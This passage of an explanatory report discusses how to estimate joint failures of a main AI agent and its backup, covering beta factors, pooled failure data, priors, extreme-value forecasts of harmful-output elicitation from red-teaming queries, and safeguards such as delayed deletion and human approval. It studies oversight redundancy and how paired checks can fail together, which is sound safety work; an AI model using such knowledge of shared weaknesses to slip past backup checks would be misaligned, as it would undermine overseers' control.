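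For two agents that each fail once in 10,000 tasks, a beta factor of 1% would imply one joint failure per million tasks, which is 100 times the rate if failures were independent. A beta factor of 10% would imply one per 100,000, or 1,000 times the independent rate. Beta factors from pumps and valves are at best a rough guide to AI agents, because a language model doesn't wear out or share a cooling system with its backup. A useful beta factor for AI agents would require companies to pool records of their own failures.

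Suppose 30 companies each contribute 20 failures by their main agent and test their backup agent on the same tasks. If the backups also fail on six of the 600 tasks, the pooled estimate of shared failure is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%. No single company could estimate its own rate nearly as precisely from 20 failures. But all six shared failures might come from one company whose two agents run on the same model. That company's rate would be 30%, while the other 29 would have no shared failures.

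The method therefore assumes that the new pair of agents resembles the pairs in the pool. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can establish this for software, because there is no agreed measure of how similar two programs or projects are. Even if there were, the evidence would accumulate slowly. Someone who started with no prior opinion and saw n successes in n earlier projects would put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1) / (n + 2). If ten earlier pairs of agents all had little overlap, there would still be a one-in-12 chance that the next pair would overlap more than that.

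The simplest beta-factor model is also limited for large populations because it assumes that a common cause disables every member of the group. If a cause disables only 12 of 20 agents, the model doesn't fit, and treating the event as a failure of all 20 would overstate S.

Nagaraj and Lee apply a related idea to fleets of agents. They treat a shared foundation model as a common shock and prove that, under their assumptions, adding agents can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real data the central open problem. The paper is preliminary, so its contribution so far is to show what kind of data regulators would need.

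### Prior assumptions

An analyst without enough data can state a prior assumption about the shared fraction c and update it with the data available. The next table shows the results for A's 20 failures, none of them shared, using a standard family of priors (beta distributions whose first parameter is 1).

| Average c before the data | Average c after the data | 95% upper limit | Expected joint failures per 100 million tasks |
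|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 13% | 455 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 10% | 333 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 83 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1 |

Someone who expected heavy overlap learns a lot from the 20 failures, while someone who assumed near-independence learns almost nothing and keeps their original estimate. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example. An engineer who can test a program for only 1,000 hours, but needs an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure, must essentially believe before testing that it will run that long.

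Comparing several priors in this way is a form of sensitivity analysis. If the company could accept 500 joint failures per 100 million tasks, all four priors support using the backup, so the company doesn't need to settle which is right. If it could accept only 100, the decision depends on the prior and the company needs better evidence. The analysis fails if every prior leaves out the true explanation. For example, none of these four gives much weight to the possibility that next month's update will put both agents on the same model.

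### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate differently. They observe that a query the model handles safely on most runs can still have a small chance of producing a harmful output. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and forecast the highest one among many more queries than were in the test.

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set, either from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many outputs.
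2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. They extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to a large deployment.

The straight line rests on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. It implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. At 10,000 queries it should be 2.25, which makes p about 0.6%, and at 100,000 it should be about 1.7, which makes p about 2%.

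Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

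The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model. The method can also miss a cause of failure that doesn't appear among the ten riskiest test queries. The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas companies handle billions of queries.

Separate forecasts for A and B, like separate error rates, can't show how often they fail together. To forecast joint failures, an evaluator would have to give both agents the same queries, multiply their elicitation probabilities for each query, and extrapolate from the highest products. The tests just described don't show that these products follow the same straight line. They might not if, for instance, A and B fail for unrelated reasons on all the test queries but share a rarer weakness that those queries don't trigger.

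### When no estimate is good enough

A company may apply several of these methods and still be unable to rule out an unacceptable joint failure rate. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini mainly suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which a safety analysis could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the test results. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that no single numerical limit suits all software, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

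The same approach would work for the agents that delete records. If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, it loses some time after a joint failure but not the data, as long as somebody notices within that period and neither agent can empty the archive. The company then no longer needs to show that both agents fail together less than once in 100 million tasks.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, only prevention reduces the risk, so monitoring can't replace such measures. This conclusion follows partly from their assumption that a reviewer can't stop a harmful action once the agent has begun it. A delay before deletion gives the reviewer time to act, so the assumption no longer holds. Some actions, such as publishing a customer's private data, take effect immediately, so the company would have to deny the agents permission to take them or require a person's approval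 first.
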